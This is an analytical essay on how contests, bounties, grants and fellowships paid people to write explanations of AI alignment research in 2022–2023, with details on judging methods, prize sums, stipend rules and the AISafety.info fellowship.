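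Losing rigour was unfortunate. A reader on the EA Forum had worried that a distillation could easily seem good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only someone in the field would catch. The reader had found such gaps in their own understanding when talking to friends who knew more. Richardson replied that there was a list of 15 possible judges and that at least one person working full time on alignment would almost certainly read the entries. The five eventual judges were all active in alignment, and they may well have marked down errors under depth of understanding.

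Another commenter thought every entry above a certain standard should earn money, because writers are more likely to take part when they are less uncertain about being paid. Richardson asked how anyone could define such a standard. A rule asking for 1,000 words on two papers, for example, would exclude somebody whose best piece was 1,500 words on one. Richardson wrote that the real bar was whether judges who knew more about AI safety believed the entrant had communicated the idea really well, and that it seemed wrong to promise a prize for anything more specific.

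The commenter thought the published criteria were already good enough. Someone who had spent about 40 hours on AI safety, for instance in an introductory course, could judge understanding and rigour reasonably well, and anything worth a B− at school could receive the lowest prize of perhaps $200. The commenter guessed that a bad entry would win a prize only about 2% of the time. Even if all 48 final entries had qualified, the prizes would have cost $9,600, not much more than the contest paid out. But Richardson could not have known beforehand how many people would enter, especially after the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten mentioned the contest. LessWrong had paid for book reviews on similar terms the previous year, but an open-ended promise would be much riskier for a small student group than a fixed set of prizes.

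### How the scoring worked

Two judges scored each entry. That makes 96 readings, or about 19 per judge if they shared the work evenly.

Some judges mark more harshly than others, so Richardson divided each score by that judge's average score. A score of 50 from a judge whose average was 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both of their judges, more than the 17 prizes on offer. Richardson ranked these entries' adjusted scores from highest to lowest, which gave each entry two ranks, one for each judge. The entry with the lowest sum of ranks came first.

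As an invented example, suppose three entries remain and the same two judges have read them all. Judge J's average score is 20 and Judge K's is 40.

| Entry | Score from J | J, adjusted | Score from K | K, adjusted | Places | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1.25 | 44 | 1.10 | 3rd and 5th | 8 |
| B | 23 | 1.15 | 52 | 1.30 | 2nd and 4th | 6 |
| C | 30 | 1.50 | 42 | 1.05 | 1st and 6th | 7 |

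Entry B wins, although C has the higher average adjusted score (1.275 against 1.225), because adding places ignores margins. C's 1.50 counts as only one place better than B's 1.30. The method favours an entry that both judges like over one that a single judge loves. This is reasonable, but it works against the X-Factor, which was meant to let a judge push an exceptional entry upwards.

Dividing each score by the judge's average corrects for a harsh judge but not for one who spreads scores widely. If two judges both average 40, but one gives scores between 36 and 44 and the other between 20 and 60, the first judge's favourite entry gets 44 ÷ 40 = 1.10 and the second's gets 60 ÷ 40 = 1.50. Every entry the second judge scored above 44 then ranks above the first judge's favourite. The usual remedy is to subtract the judge's average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the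 scores typically lie from the average. If the standard deviations are 2 and 10, both favourites get 2. With only 19 or so scores per judge, the standard deviation would be a rough estimate, and neither method helps if one judge happens to receive a weaker batch than another.

The X-Factor could also hurt entries that didn't receive it. If a judge's 19 entries average 40 points and the judge gives one of them 19 bonus points, the average rises to 41. Another entry that scored 41 was above average before the bonus but is now exactly average, so it misses the cut, although the judge's opinion of it hasn't changed.

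Richardson did not rely entirely on the formula and looked again at entries that one judge had placed above average and the other below. One of them qualified for an award anyway, because one judge had scored it very high and the other only slightly below average. The record of the scores then turned out to contain a mistake, and the entry received $500. This probably explains why Richardson gave six prizes of $500 and nine of $250, when the announcement had allowed for up to five and ten.

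### Entries, prizes and costs

About 165 people filled in a form to express interest, and students at 26 universities sent in 48 entries, not counting revisions and accidental duplicates. The AI Alignment Prize had attracted a similar number of entries in its first round.

Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won first prize for *Understanding Selection Theorems*, which explains Wentworth's research programme on what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or machine-learning training tends to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, based on a paper about universal adversarial perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single small change that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the pictures it is added to. Three other entries received honourable mentions.

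The contest awarded one prize of $2,500, one of $1,250, six of $500 and nine of $250. These totaled $9,000, which is $250 more than the announced maximum. Seventeen of the 48 entries won money, and the average across all entries was $187.50. It is not clear who funded the prizes.

Richardson estimated spending 60 to 80 hours on the contest, with other people spending about 70 more in total on advertising, fundraising, collaborating and scoring. The total of 130 to 150 hours comes to about three hours per entry and eight per prize. At $50 an hour, the lowest of Gleave's prices for a junior safety researcher's time, the work was worth $6,500 to $7,500, which is over 40 percent of the contest's cost including the prize money.

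Even so, the judges must have had little time for each entry. If reading had taken up all 70 hours, each reading would have averaged 44 minutes, but those hours also covered other work, so the true average must be lower. That is enough time for a judge who already knows the source to form a good opinion of an explanation. It is hardly enough to read an unfamiliar technical paper and check the explanation against it for the subtle misunderstandings that the EA Forum reader had in mind. Richardson advised later organisers to allow more time for judging than they expect to need.

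### What the organiser claimed for it

Richardson thought the contest would be worth the time if it led a few more people to pursue careers in AI safety, or brought opportunities to researchers who would not otherwise have had them. Richardson believed both were at least somewhat on track. The evidence came largely from Berkeley, where most of the five entries were from people who had had no contact with the club. One of them won $500. A couple later joined the club's summer reading groups or came to its social events, and one was about to attend a conference on effective altruism. Richardson's first, smaller contest had drawn only seven entries, but it had attracted two talented computer science students who were new to AI safety.

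How entrants heard about the contest partly indicates whether they would have taken an interest in alignment anyway. Nearly half of the Berkeley entrants had seen a flyer, often in the common rooms used by mathematics and computer science students, and someone who learned of alignment from a flyer was probably not about to join the club. At other universities, entrants most often named digital advertising, followed by their local effective altruism or AI safety group. Members of these groups would already have known about the subject, though the contest may have got them to write something. Richardson hired two students part-time to publicise the contest at Berkeley and found that running a stall there, close to final exams, was completely useless.

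Winning also made people easier to recommend. Organisers of other events had asked for the winners' details to invite them, and Richardson could now point to something concrete when asked to suggest promising students. The winners also had the kind of sample that Wentworth had told beginners to collect, and a funder can learn more from a piece that won an award from judges who work in the field than from the piece alone.

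Richardson also asked Wentworth for feedback. Wentworth thought the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS (now MATS), a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers. He was well placed to judge, since the winning entry explained his own work. Richardson took his opinion as a sign that the contest could, to some degree, identify people with a talent for alignment research. But Wentworth's opinion covers only one entrant, and testing the claim would also require assessing a few who did not win. If they were at the right level for MATS too, the contest would have attracted able people without showing which entrants were the most able.

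Richardson reported less about the explanations themselves. Richardson, who had not studied computer science, found the entries helpful, as did a couple of other people who had read them. Richardson gave no estimate of how many people read the entries or how much time they saved researchers, which is consistent with the announcement having listed useful distillations last.

### Paying for persuasion

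While the Berkeley contest was still open, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, offered $20,000, more than twice as much money, for much shorter texts. The organisers published the terms in *[$20K in Prizes] AI Safety Arguments Competition* on 26 April 2022 and gave writers until 27 May. They wanted arguments that AI risk is real and important, written as a paragraph or a single line of at most 25 words and addressed to policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. Writers could post as many entries as they liked as comments. The arguments did not have to be original, and the organisers might reward both the author of an existing passage and the person who found it.

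Entries could take only a minute to write, so the contest received more than 800. Several compared humanity to ants whose nest is where somebody wants to build. Another cited forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at around 5 percent, then asked how willing the reader would be to swallow a pill from a pile of 100 if five were poisonous. Some contributors were unsure whom they were quoting, and one thought a line was somebody else's but didn't know whose.

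The Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* describes what happened to the entries. Twenty-nine volunteers made a first selection, the staff reviewed and fact-checked it, and the Center released roughly the top 10 percent in a public spreadsheet, in random order. If about 80 arguments shared the money, each earned $250 on average, the same as the lowest prize at Berkeley. When a reader asked for a ranking by effectiveness, the organisers replied that they did not have enough data to rank the winners accurately. They had planned to test the arguments on each audience and collect feedback, but had presumably not got very far by August. In announcing its next competition, the Center quoted a winning entry that included a remark by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, about how many researchers used to roll their eyes at the idea of artificial general intelligence.

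A LessWrong commenter, apparently Wentworth, complained that the project sounded "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for arguments optimised to convince rather than to be true, paid for only one side, and asked for one-liners. He accepted that it might be worth doing and did not want the site to remove it, but he thought a mild stigma would usefully stop people from doing this sort of thing lightly. He suggested rewarding quick, memorable communication instead of persuasion.

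One of the organisers answered that the rules already excluded misleading arguments and that they wanted sound arguments that were also effective. This only partly answers the first complaint, because true statements can still mislead if they all come from one side, and a policymaker who hears only these will not know the best replies. Other readers therefore proposed giving half the prize money to arguments against worrying about AI, or a share of it to refutations of the entries. Opponents said that the Center would be paying to equip the other side and might cancel out its own work. Another organiser was willing to consider arguments on both sides but noted that the aim was public outreach, not debate within the community. The published terms still asked for arguments on one side only.

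Somebody then asked how a judge could grade communication. Persuasion is easy to measure, because a judge can ask people how seriously they take AI risk on a five-point scale before and after they see the argument. In one reply, somebody proposed a multiple-choice test of whether people who had heard an explanation could answer as somebody worried about AI would, even if they remained unconvinced. Such a test would suit distillation very well because it measures readers' understanding, but it takes more work to write than a five-point scale and would need new questions for every topic.

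The site's moderators first put the announcement on the front page without much thought. After the complaint, they moved it to the author's personal blog, where fewer people would see it, because front-page posts are supposed to explain rather than persuade. They did not mean the move as a judgement that the competition would do harm.

### The bounty for public materials

The Center's second competition ran from 4 August to 31 December 2022 and was closer to distillation. It offered up to ten bounties of $2,000 for explanations of AI safety that people who had never read a book or technical paper on the subject could understand. Entries had to bring together several sources and could be videos, podcasts or infographics. The organisers wanted them to cover more ground than the Berkeley entries, at a higher level. They particularly wanted explanations of deceptive AI, power-seeking systems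 and "enfeeblement", the worry that people will come to depend too heavily on machines.

The Center for AI Safety judged entries roughly by whether it would want to use them for outreach. It awarded bounties as entries came in and refused to reward anything it believed to be false or misleading. As with the earlier arguments, a funder with a message to spread chose the winners, but writers now had room to explain and could disagree with the Center on particular points.

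One commenter thought the bounties were too small because an outstanding piece could take more than 100 hours. Even a winner would then earn less than $20 an hour, and the writer might not win. The commenter suspected that a few outstanding pieces would have most of the effect, in which case the bounty was least attractive to the writers whose work would matter most.

Another commenter asked where the pieces would appear, since an article for a news site differs from a policy report or a PDF attached to an email. The organisers expected to help publish some of the best ones but guaranteed nothing, so most writers would have to find their own readers. A third commenter, who was not an expert, offered to write up a topic if someone who knew AI safety well would explain it over a call or two. This arrangement resembles Wentworth's adjunct distiller, except that the writer was looking for the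 researcher and would be paid only if the piece won.

The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme paid for the bounty at first. The organisers later found other funding and kept the competition open. They said they had been awarding prizes throughout and would publish the results in January 2023. A reader later asked in the LessWrong thread whether the results had appeared, and nobody there replied.

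## 2022 and 2023: grants to individual explainers

In the year after Wentworth's call, the Long-Term Future Fund paid several people to distil research. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers January 2022 to the end of April 2023, a period in which the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. Five of these, totalling $247,502 or about 2 percent of the money, were for distillation or for synthesising existing research. Four more, totalling $124,544, paid for closely related work.

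| Recipient | Decided | Sum | Purpose | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Hallgren | June 2022 | $14,600 | Three months to set up a course in distilling papers | $58,400 |
| David Udell | October 2022 | $100,000 | A year of distillation and conceptual research | $100,000 |
| Alexander Lintz | January 2023 | $69,940 | Six months of distillation and coordination in AI governance | $139,880 |
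| Liam Carroll | February 2023 | $8,000 | Six weeks to write posts on singular learning theory | $69,333 |
| Robert Miles | March 2023 | $54,962 | More places on the AISafety.info fellowship | – |
| *Close to distillation* | | | | |
| Gergely Szucs | June 2022 | $70,000 | Six months to write an overview of alignment research and begin contributing | $140,000 |
| Chris Patrick | June 2022 | $5,000 | A guide for laypeople to AI safety researchers and their recent work | – |
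| Daniel Filan | January 2023 | $23,544 | Twelve podcast episodes | – |
| Sam Marks and two others | January 2023 | $26,000 | Three weeks to review alignment agendas | about $150,000 each |

The yearly rates are calculated by assuming that the whole sum was pay for full-time work. Wentworth received $180,000 in September 2022 for a year of research on natural abstractions, nearly three-quarters of the combined total of the five distillation grants.

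The 2 percent could be too high or too low. Udell's grant also covered original research, and excluding it lowers the share to 1.2 percent. The fund also gave $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off, $50,000 for a general book on the threat from advanced AI and $24,800 for outreach in France. Counting these and the four neighbouring grants as distillation raises the share to 4.5 percent.

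Some explainers may also be missing from the record. Fifty-two grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report publicly on their grants. If a tenth of that money went to distillation, the share rises from the original 2 percent to 3.2 percent. For most of the other grants, the record gives only a one-line purpose, and somebody with a stipend for "alignment research" may have spent half of it writing explanations. Even with all these additions, the share stays below 6 percent.

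### The reasons on record

The fund's managers explained 15 of the 327 grants at length, including only one of the nine in the table, Filan's. The other eight have just a name, a sum, a date and a line of description, so an outsider cannot tell whether the managers had resolved the doubt Gleave raised in 2021 that such a small field needed much distillation.

Filan's grant was for AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in which he interviews researchers about their work. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported it before, listing $5,280 for audio editing, transcription and recording space in its May 2021 report. Asya Bergal, the manager who assessed that application, had listened to or read several episodes and thought Filan asked good questions. She sometimes understood a researcher's talk better than the paper, and at least one of Filan's listeners had the same experience. She also thought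 informal conversation shows why someone did the research and how confident they are in its conclusions, both of which published work tends to hide.

At the time, Filan reported 200 to 400 downloads per episode. One guide to podcasting put that in the top 10 to 25 percent of all podcasts, a measure that Bergal called pretty dubious. She still thought the downloads and the anecdotes were enough to justify a grant of that size.

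The 2023 grant was more than four times as large because it also paid for Filan's own time. It came to $1,962 per episode, or $6.54 per download at 300 downloads, the middle of the earlier range. If a researcher's time is worth $100 an hour, an episode would have to save about four minutes per download to cover that cost. That is a low threshold, but not every download is played, and an interview takes far longer than four minutes to hear.

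Bergal gave the same reasons as before. Filan had sent survey data on how people rated AXRP against other alignment resources, but Bergal did not look at it closely because she already leaned towards funding him. That is understandable for a grant of $23,544, though such evidence that people use an explanation is rare in this field.

Another grant in the same report is a stronger argument for paying explainers than the managers' own comments on distillation. The fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 towards two years of work on her mathematical research agenda. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the application, said he had engaged little with the central part of the work, which was technically dense, and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He relied on references and on the quality of Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. He had heard that Filan's interview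 with Kosoy was a better introduction than the earlier material, but it came out too late to help him decide.

Olah and Carter's calculation counts the hours researchers spend understanding one another. It leaves out funders, who allocate a great deal of money and cannot always follow the applications they receive. In July 2022 the fund also gave one person $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy had sought an explainer for, before starting at MATS. If a good introduction halved that cost for four such people, the fund would save $8,800, slightly more than it paid Carroll for his posts on singular learning theory.

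### How the fund set stipends

When the fund paid for someone's time, managers often used a rule of thumb, especially for new applicants without a track record. They took roughly 70 percent of what they estimated the applicant would earn in industry for similar work in the same place. If the applicant had asked for about that much, the fund granted the request. If not, the manager considered changing the amount based on the applicant's record, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the figure.

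Habryka wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves without much haggling. He thought pay that was too low would send many of the best people into industry, while pay that was too high would attract people who expected little supervision and hoped to get away without much visible progress. He also thought self-employed people should earn 20 to 40 percent more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

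The rule is hard to apply to distillers, because industry has no job quite like theirs. A manager would reach very different sums depending on whether they compared a distiller with a technical writer or a machine-learning researcher. The fund did not publish its calculation for any of the nine grants. Lintz's rate would fit somebody who could earn about $150,000 in industry: 70 percent of that is $105,000, and an extra 30 percent for self-employment makes $136,500. Carroll's rate was half of Lintz's, possibly because he lived in Australia or because he asked for less.

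Udell's stipend suggests that the fund did not value distillation less than research. In the month it gave him $100,000 for a year, it gave another applicant $96,000 for a year of alignment research. Olah and Carter had complained that colleagues do not count explanation as a real contribution, but in this case the pay was nearly equal. However, Udell was also doing research, and neither stipend came with the benefits or security of a job.

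Paying people according to what they could earn elsewhere makes some explanations expensive. Using Gleave's figure of $100 for an hour of a junior researcher's time, Carroll's posts had to save other people 80 hours to be worth the money. Udell's year of work had to save them 1,000 hours, unless the research half of the grant was valuable in some other way.

### Less money and more applicants

The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Meanwhile, the money available to projects of this kind fell, partly because FTX had collapsed. At the end of 2022 the fund raised the score an application needed to receive money. Bergal estimated that the new threshold would have excluded 28 percent of the grants made earlier that year, if the managers had scored consistently.

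The higher bar did not obviously hurt distillers. Five of the nine grants in the table, worth $182,446 in total, came in the first three months of 2023, compared with four, worth $189,600 in total, in all of 2022. With so few grants, this may be luck, or perhaps more people applied for this kind of work after Wentworth made it respectable.

The fund was running short by 3 July 2023, when it had $992,870.53 in reserve, about what it had spent each month that spring. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that cleared its bar. Bergal expected to make several of them after a fundraising round in which Open Philanthropy had promised to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. She also expected the bar to vary more from then on, depending on individual donations.

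For somebody planning to live on distillation, a shifting funding bar is worse than a high but fixed one. A writer could submit an application that scored well enough to deserve funding and still wait months without the money. Habryka was also reconsidering stipends. He thought it plausible, though he was very unsure, that the fund should pay people substantially less and accept losing some of them so that it could better survive sudden falls in its income.

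### The Distillation for Alignment Practicum

Hallgren's grant paid for an attempt to teach distillation. He and others had started work on a course at about the time of Wentworth's call. Wentworth advised them to rebuild it from scratch, and it became a practicum, by which they meant something more like a study circle than a course. Hallgren named Callum McDougall as his co-lead in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum* (2022). He posted the announcement on 18 August and planned to start the trial run in the week of 16 September, while the Center for AI Safety's bounty for public materials was open.

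The organisers wanted three to five groups, each with a facilitator and three or four fellows, for a total of 9 to 20 fellows. If the grant was the only expense, the programme would cost between $730 and about $1,620 per fellow. They sought people who had something they wanted to distil and had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory alignment course, or had equivalent knowledge.

The practicum was to last six weeks. Fellows would form a hypothesis about what makes a distillation helpful, test it by writing one, and revise the hypothesis, in a loop that Hallgren compared to the scientific method.

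- **Week 1:** why distillations are valuable to the field, and how to judge the likely impact of one.
- **Week 2:** how to structure and write a distillation. Fellows would read about the working habits of successful researchers and writers, and examine what made certain foundational papers so compelling.
- **Week 3:** how to understand the source, including how to review a literature and break down a complex idea.
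- **Weeks 4 and 5:** writing, with a rough but complete version due at the end of week 4 and a full post at the end of week 5. Discussion sessions would provide feedback.
- **Week 6:** what worked, what the fellow would do differently, and how to make a living from distillation.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy, *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, had applied immediately but found the opening weeks too theoretical. The applicant wanted fellows to write a short distillation in the first week and refine it after feedback, saying this was probably by far the best way to improve. That seems right, because under the published plan a fellow who misunderstood what newcomers find difficult would not discover it until the fourth week, and the schedule did not include a test reader from outside the group. The applicant described distillation as "Plan B" in case a career in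 research engineering did not work out.

The curriculum divided distillation into several kinds. "Bushwhacking" meant clearing up a confusing piece of work, and "propagating" meant carrying an idea to a new audience, as Miles does. It also included exercises in translating ideas between fields, mapping the whole field and inventing new kinds of distillation. Another reader could no longer tell what "distillation" meant, and asked how any of this differed from doing conceptual research and presenting it clearly. Hallgren replied that he had low confidence in the categories, and defined a distillation as existing research reinterpreted in a new light. He defended the jargon, arguing that someone who says "I'm bushwhacking this post" tells others more than someone who says "I'm distilling" it.

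His definition includes a good deal of original research. That may not matter in a study circle, but a funder has to decide whether a grantee did the work. This is hard to do for a stipend like Udell's, which was for "distillation and conceptual research", if the funder cannot distinguish the two.

Reports on how the practicum went and lists of what the fellows wrote are not easy to find. Few later posts link to the announcement. One that does is a January 2023 summary of the case for working on AI risk by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The summary's author may have been a fellow, but the link alone doesn't prove it.

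Hallgren (2023) returned to the subject in March with *The Benefits of Distillation in Research*. The essay does not discuss the practicum because he had written it six months earlier, around the time the trial was due to start. It argues that distillation saves reading time and also helps researchers solve problems. They often do this by borrowing an approach from another area, and they can borrow more quickly if somebody has clearly explained what each approach is good for. This is a useful addition to the research-debt argument because it gives researchers a reason to read explanations of work they don't plan to continue. But Hallgren supports it with invented examples, and the results of the trial would have been better evidence.

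In October 2022, when the six weeks were due to end, the fund gave him another $10,000 for a different project, setting up AI safety groups at Swedish universities.

### Five posts on singular learning theory

Carroll's grant was one of the smallest, and its results are the easiest to trace. In 2021 he had finished a master's thesis at the University of Melbourne on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years. The fund paid him to rewrite the thesis so that computer scientists could read it. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll says the grant enabled him to write the posts, which put the thesis into "a more palatable format".

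The theory concerns models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input *x* by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*, so that its output is *abx*. If the correct output is always zero, every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect. These settings form two crossing lines, while the classical theory assumes a single best point.

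This changes how much a statistician should penalise a model for complexity. A standard criterion for a model with *d* parameters and *n* data points adds a penalty of (*d*/2) log *n*. Watanabe showed that for models like this one the penalty is roughly λ log *n*, where λ depends on the shape of the region of nearly perfect settings and can be much smaller than *d*/2. In the example, *d*/2 is 1 but λ is ½, so the network with two weights pays about the same penalty as an ordinary model with one. In outline, Watanabe's formula scores a region of settings as

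*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the average error of the best setting there, and the lower score wins.

Suppose one region has an error of 0.20 and a λ of 2, while another has an error of 0.19 and a λ of 10 (the numbers are invented). With little data, the simpler region dominates despite its larger error. After about 7,100 data points, the more accurate region dominates instead, and the model's preferred behaviour changes abruptly. This change is called a phase transition. Carroll produced phase transitions in small networks by varying the function they had to learn, and showed them in animations. Some alignment researchers hope the same idea will explain how abilities appear suddenly as a network trains, but Carroll labelled that application speculative.

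Carroll published the series between 16 and 24 June 2023, in five parts:

- *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (16 June)
- *The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* (16 June)
- *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (18 June)
- *Neural Networks are Singular* (20 June)
- *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (24 June)

In *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll (2023) acknowledged the fund's grant and thanked his thesis supervisor, Daniel Murfet, as his "editor-in-chief". He wrote the series to accompany a workshop on singular learning theory and alignment that same month. LessWrong estimates that the five posts take 72 minutes to read. A planned last post on alignment grew into a separate research agenda, which others published. One commenter thought he had been unfair to the classical theory, parts of which measure a model by the range of behaviour it can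 produce, not by its number of parameters.

The conditions for this grant were favourable. Carroll had already learned the material during his master's degree, an expert checked his drafts, and the workshop gave him a deadline and an audience. The fund paid only for the writing. He might have explained some of the material anyway, since he was committed to the subject, but a recent graduate with no salary has little reason to spend six weeks on it.

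A similar project, *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*, raised its money on Manifund, a site where anyone can back a project. Farrugia-Roberts, who had given Carroll comments on his posts, asked for six weeks' salary to write a literature review for newcomers. The request was for $10,530, based on a yearly rate of $91,260, and the project raised $10,650. Two funders were now paying for introductions to the same young field, though a literature review and a set of worked examples suit somewhat different readers.

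According to his profile on the website of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Carroll went on to work as an independent researcher with money from another funder, Lightspeed Grants. He co-authored research papers and wrote many more posts explaining the theory. The institute then hired him to build safety tools based on the theory.

### What can be traced of the rest

Filan's podcast continued well after his grant, and the fund did not specify which twelve episodes it had paid for. The 31st episode, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), came out by May 2024. In it, Murfet, who was Carroll's supervisor, discussed how the theory reached alignment research and whether it might also help people build more powerful AI.

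The result of Lintz's grant is harder to trace. The best candidate is *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025), evidently by the same person. It summarised recent developments, such as the new Trump presidency and forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner, and argued that they had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. This is the kind of synthesis the grant described, but it appeared on 28 January 2025, about eighteen months after a six-month stipend from January 2023 would have run out. Lintz may have written mainly for private circulation. People in AI governance share many documents that way, and in March 2023 the fund paid $15,000 towards a hub for sharing them.

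Bergal and colleagues give no titles to the grants to Udell, Szucs, Patrick and Marks. Udell was to work with Team Shard, a group studying how an AI system's values form during training, so his role somewhat resembled the adjunct distiller Wentworth had described. Szucs's grant was partly a way into the field, since the overview was to come before any contribution. The fund paid Marks and his two colleagues about $8,700 each to spend three weeks reading and judging other people's research plans. Such a review might be worth the price to a single funder or research group that read it, even if it was never published.

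## 2023: a paid fellowship for writing AISafety.info

In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles $54,962 for AISafety.info, also called Stampy, a website of short answers to questions about the danger from advanced AI. Miles had started the site, and volunteers had been working towards it for about three years. Carroll and Lintz had each used their grants from the fund for their own projects, but Miles's grant went to the site's team, which had already begun hiring writers and wanted more.

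According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the site covers only dangers on the scale of human extinction that future AI systems might cause by acting in ways nobody intended. It leaves out smaller risks, existing systems and deliberate misuse. The site aims to inform people about this danger without promoting any particular policy, and to represent all the major positions where researchers disagree. Unlike the Center for AI Safety's argument competition, it did not set out to pay for one side of a debate, though its focus on extinction inevitably puts that worry ahead of others.

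### One link for everybody

The *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* announcement argued that people who want to help a friend learn about alignment have trouble knowing which of many scattered texts will suit that friend. It proposed a single site to send anyone to, whatever they already knew. The site would give short answers, link to the best longer treatments, and keep reference documents up to date, such as an overview of what each organisation in the field was working on.

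Ordinary FAQs tend to be too long to search or too short to contain the reader's question. The team designed its interface to avoid both problems. A visitor sees a few questions, and opening one brings up related ones. The search box matches questions by meaning as well as by exact words, and a visitor who finds nothing can ask the editors to write an answer.

All this depended on having enough good answers, and the volunteers had not managed to write enough in their spare time. The team called the existing text "seed content" and admitted that the site was not yet comprehensive.

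A reader asked whether the Center for AI Safety's two contests had inspired the fellowship, and whether anyone considered them successes. The team replied that they had not inspired it, because as far as it knew the contests had no "clear outlet for use of the outputs". But the team had a site, and Miles could send large numbers of people there from his YouTube channel once the content was good enough.

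The criticism was largely fair, since the Center had left most writers to find their own readers. Contest entries also usually stay unchanged after the deadline, whereas editors can correct answers on a website years later. But a website is useful only if people visit it, and the plan relied heavily on an audience Miles had built elsewhere.

### Choosing fellows by their work

The team offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Applicants had until 6 March 2023 to join Miles's Discord server and start writing and improving answers there. They then filled in a form listing their contributions. Applicants who were available for less than three months could tell the team, which would take it into account.

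This was close to an unpaid trial period. It carried some of the risk of a contest, since applicants did most of the work before the decision, but an unsuccessful applicant's answer could still go on the site. The organisers could also see things a writing sample doesn't show, such as how someone takes criticism. They wanted fellows who wrote consistently good questions and answers, gave other writers great feedback, and helped the project in less obvious ways, such as running working sessions or welcoming newcomers.

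To judge the feedback, the team relied partly on EigenKarma, a voting system that volunteers in the same circle had built. People on the Discord server could react to a helpful comment with a stamp, which counted as a vote for its author. Unlike forum karma, EigenKarma has no single public total, and a person's score depends on whose point of view it is calculated from. If you vote for somebody, your vote counts as a little trust in them, and slightly less in the people they have voted for. The name refers to eigenvectors, which mathematicians use to find a set of scores consistent with everybody passing trust on to everybody else.

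Suppose an organiser gives six stamps to Applicant A and four to Applicant B. A gives four stamps to B and one to Applicant C, and B gives stamps only to C. Each person passes on half of the trust they hold, divided in proportion to the stamps they give.

| Applicant | From the organiser | Passed on by A | Passed on by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | – | – | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.24 | – | 0.64 |
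| C | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The organiser gave A more stamps than B, but B finishes ahead because A, whom the organiser trusts, thinks highly of B. C earns a respectable score with no stamps from the organiser. Someone with 100 stamps scores zero if they all come from friends nobody else has voted for, so people can't raise their scores just by voting for each other.

The system suits a small team that cannot read every comment. The team did not publish whose point of view it used, though the organisers' own would be the natural choice. Scoring from their point of view may overlook newcomers who mostly help other newcomers. A stamp also endorses a suggestion and gives more weight to its author's later stamps, so a careful voter may withhold one from an excellent suggestion by somebody with generally poor judgement. The organisers were sensible to treat the score as only part of the evidence.

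### What the fellowship paid

Five fellows received $2,500 a month for three months, a total of $37,500. According to the announcement, Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens (SHfHS), a small funder, approached the team and paid for the programme.

The stipend was equivalent to $30,000 a year, or about $14 an hour for a 40-hour week. Hallgren's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid about twice that rate, and Lintz's paid more than four times as much. The fund's rule of thumb starts from 70 percent of an applicant's likely pay in industry. By that rule, it would offer $30,000 to someone who could earn about $43,000 in industry, or about $33,000 if it added 30 percent because the fellows were contractors.

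There are decent reasons for the difference. Fellows could live anywhere, and $2,500 a month buys much more in some countries than in California. They did not need a track record, and they got colleagues, editors and a place to publish. The team also presented the work as a way into research, and people often accept less money for training. But a writer who could explain technical alignment research unaided could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund and hope for at least twice as much, so the fellowship was most attractive to beginners.

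Later in 2023, AISafety.info applied for funding on the site Manifund. In the application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team reported that it had received about $46,000 from SHfHS and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, all for writing fellowships. That would pay for 13 full fellowships of $7,500, with $2,500 left over. The team described the fellows and their colleagues as a group of five to ten people, which fits two cohorts of six or seven fellows, unless some of the money paid for supervision. Steven Kaas led the fellows, and Miles was to be the quality control manager.

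### The second cohort and the write-a-thons

On 3 June 2023, as the first fellowship was nearing its end, AISafety.info announced another, to run from 3 July to 2 October at the same pay. It would have at least five places, and part-time fellowships would probably be possible. Fellows would edit old answers and write new ones.

This time the trial was a three-day "write-a-thon", held from 16 to 18 June with Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons. Participants wrote articles for the site and edited one another's. Anyone busy that weekend could choose three consecutive days before it. Fellows would be chosen mainly for writing good articles and helping other writers. The best four entrants would win $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and another serious entrant, chosen at random, would win $200. The random prize gave weaker writers some reason to finish, although with 20 of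 them in the draw, each one's expected winnings would be only $10.

AISafety.info's guide for participants shows that the organisers valued cooperation. People who had been useful to others could apply for the fellowship without submitting an article. Entrants had to rank the people who had helped them most, and fellowship applicants also ranked the people they most wanted to work with. These rankings are simpler than EigenKarma and harder to misread, but they require applicants to praise their rivals. Members of the first cohort could apply again without taking part in the event. Someone who served in both cohorts would have earned $15,000 over about six months, the closest the programme came to offering a steady job.

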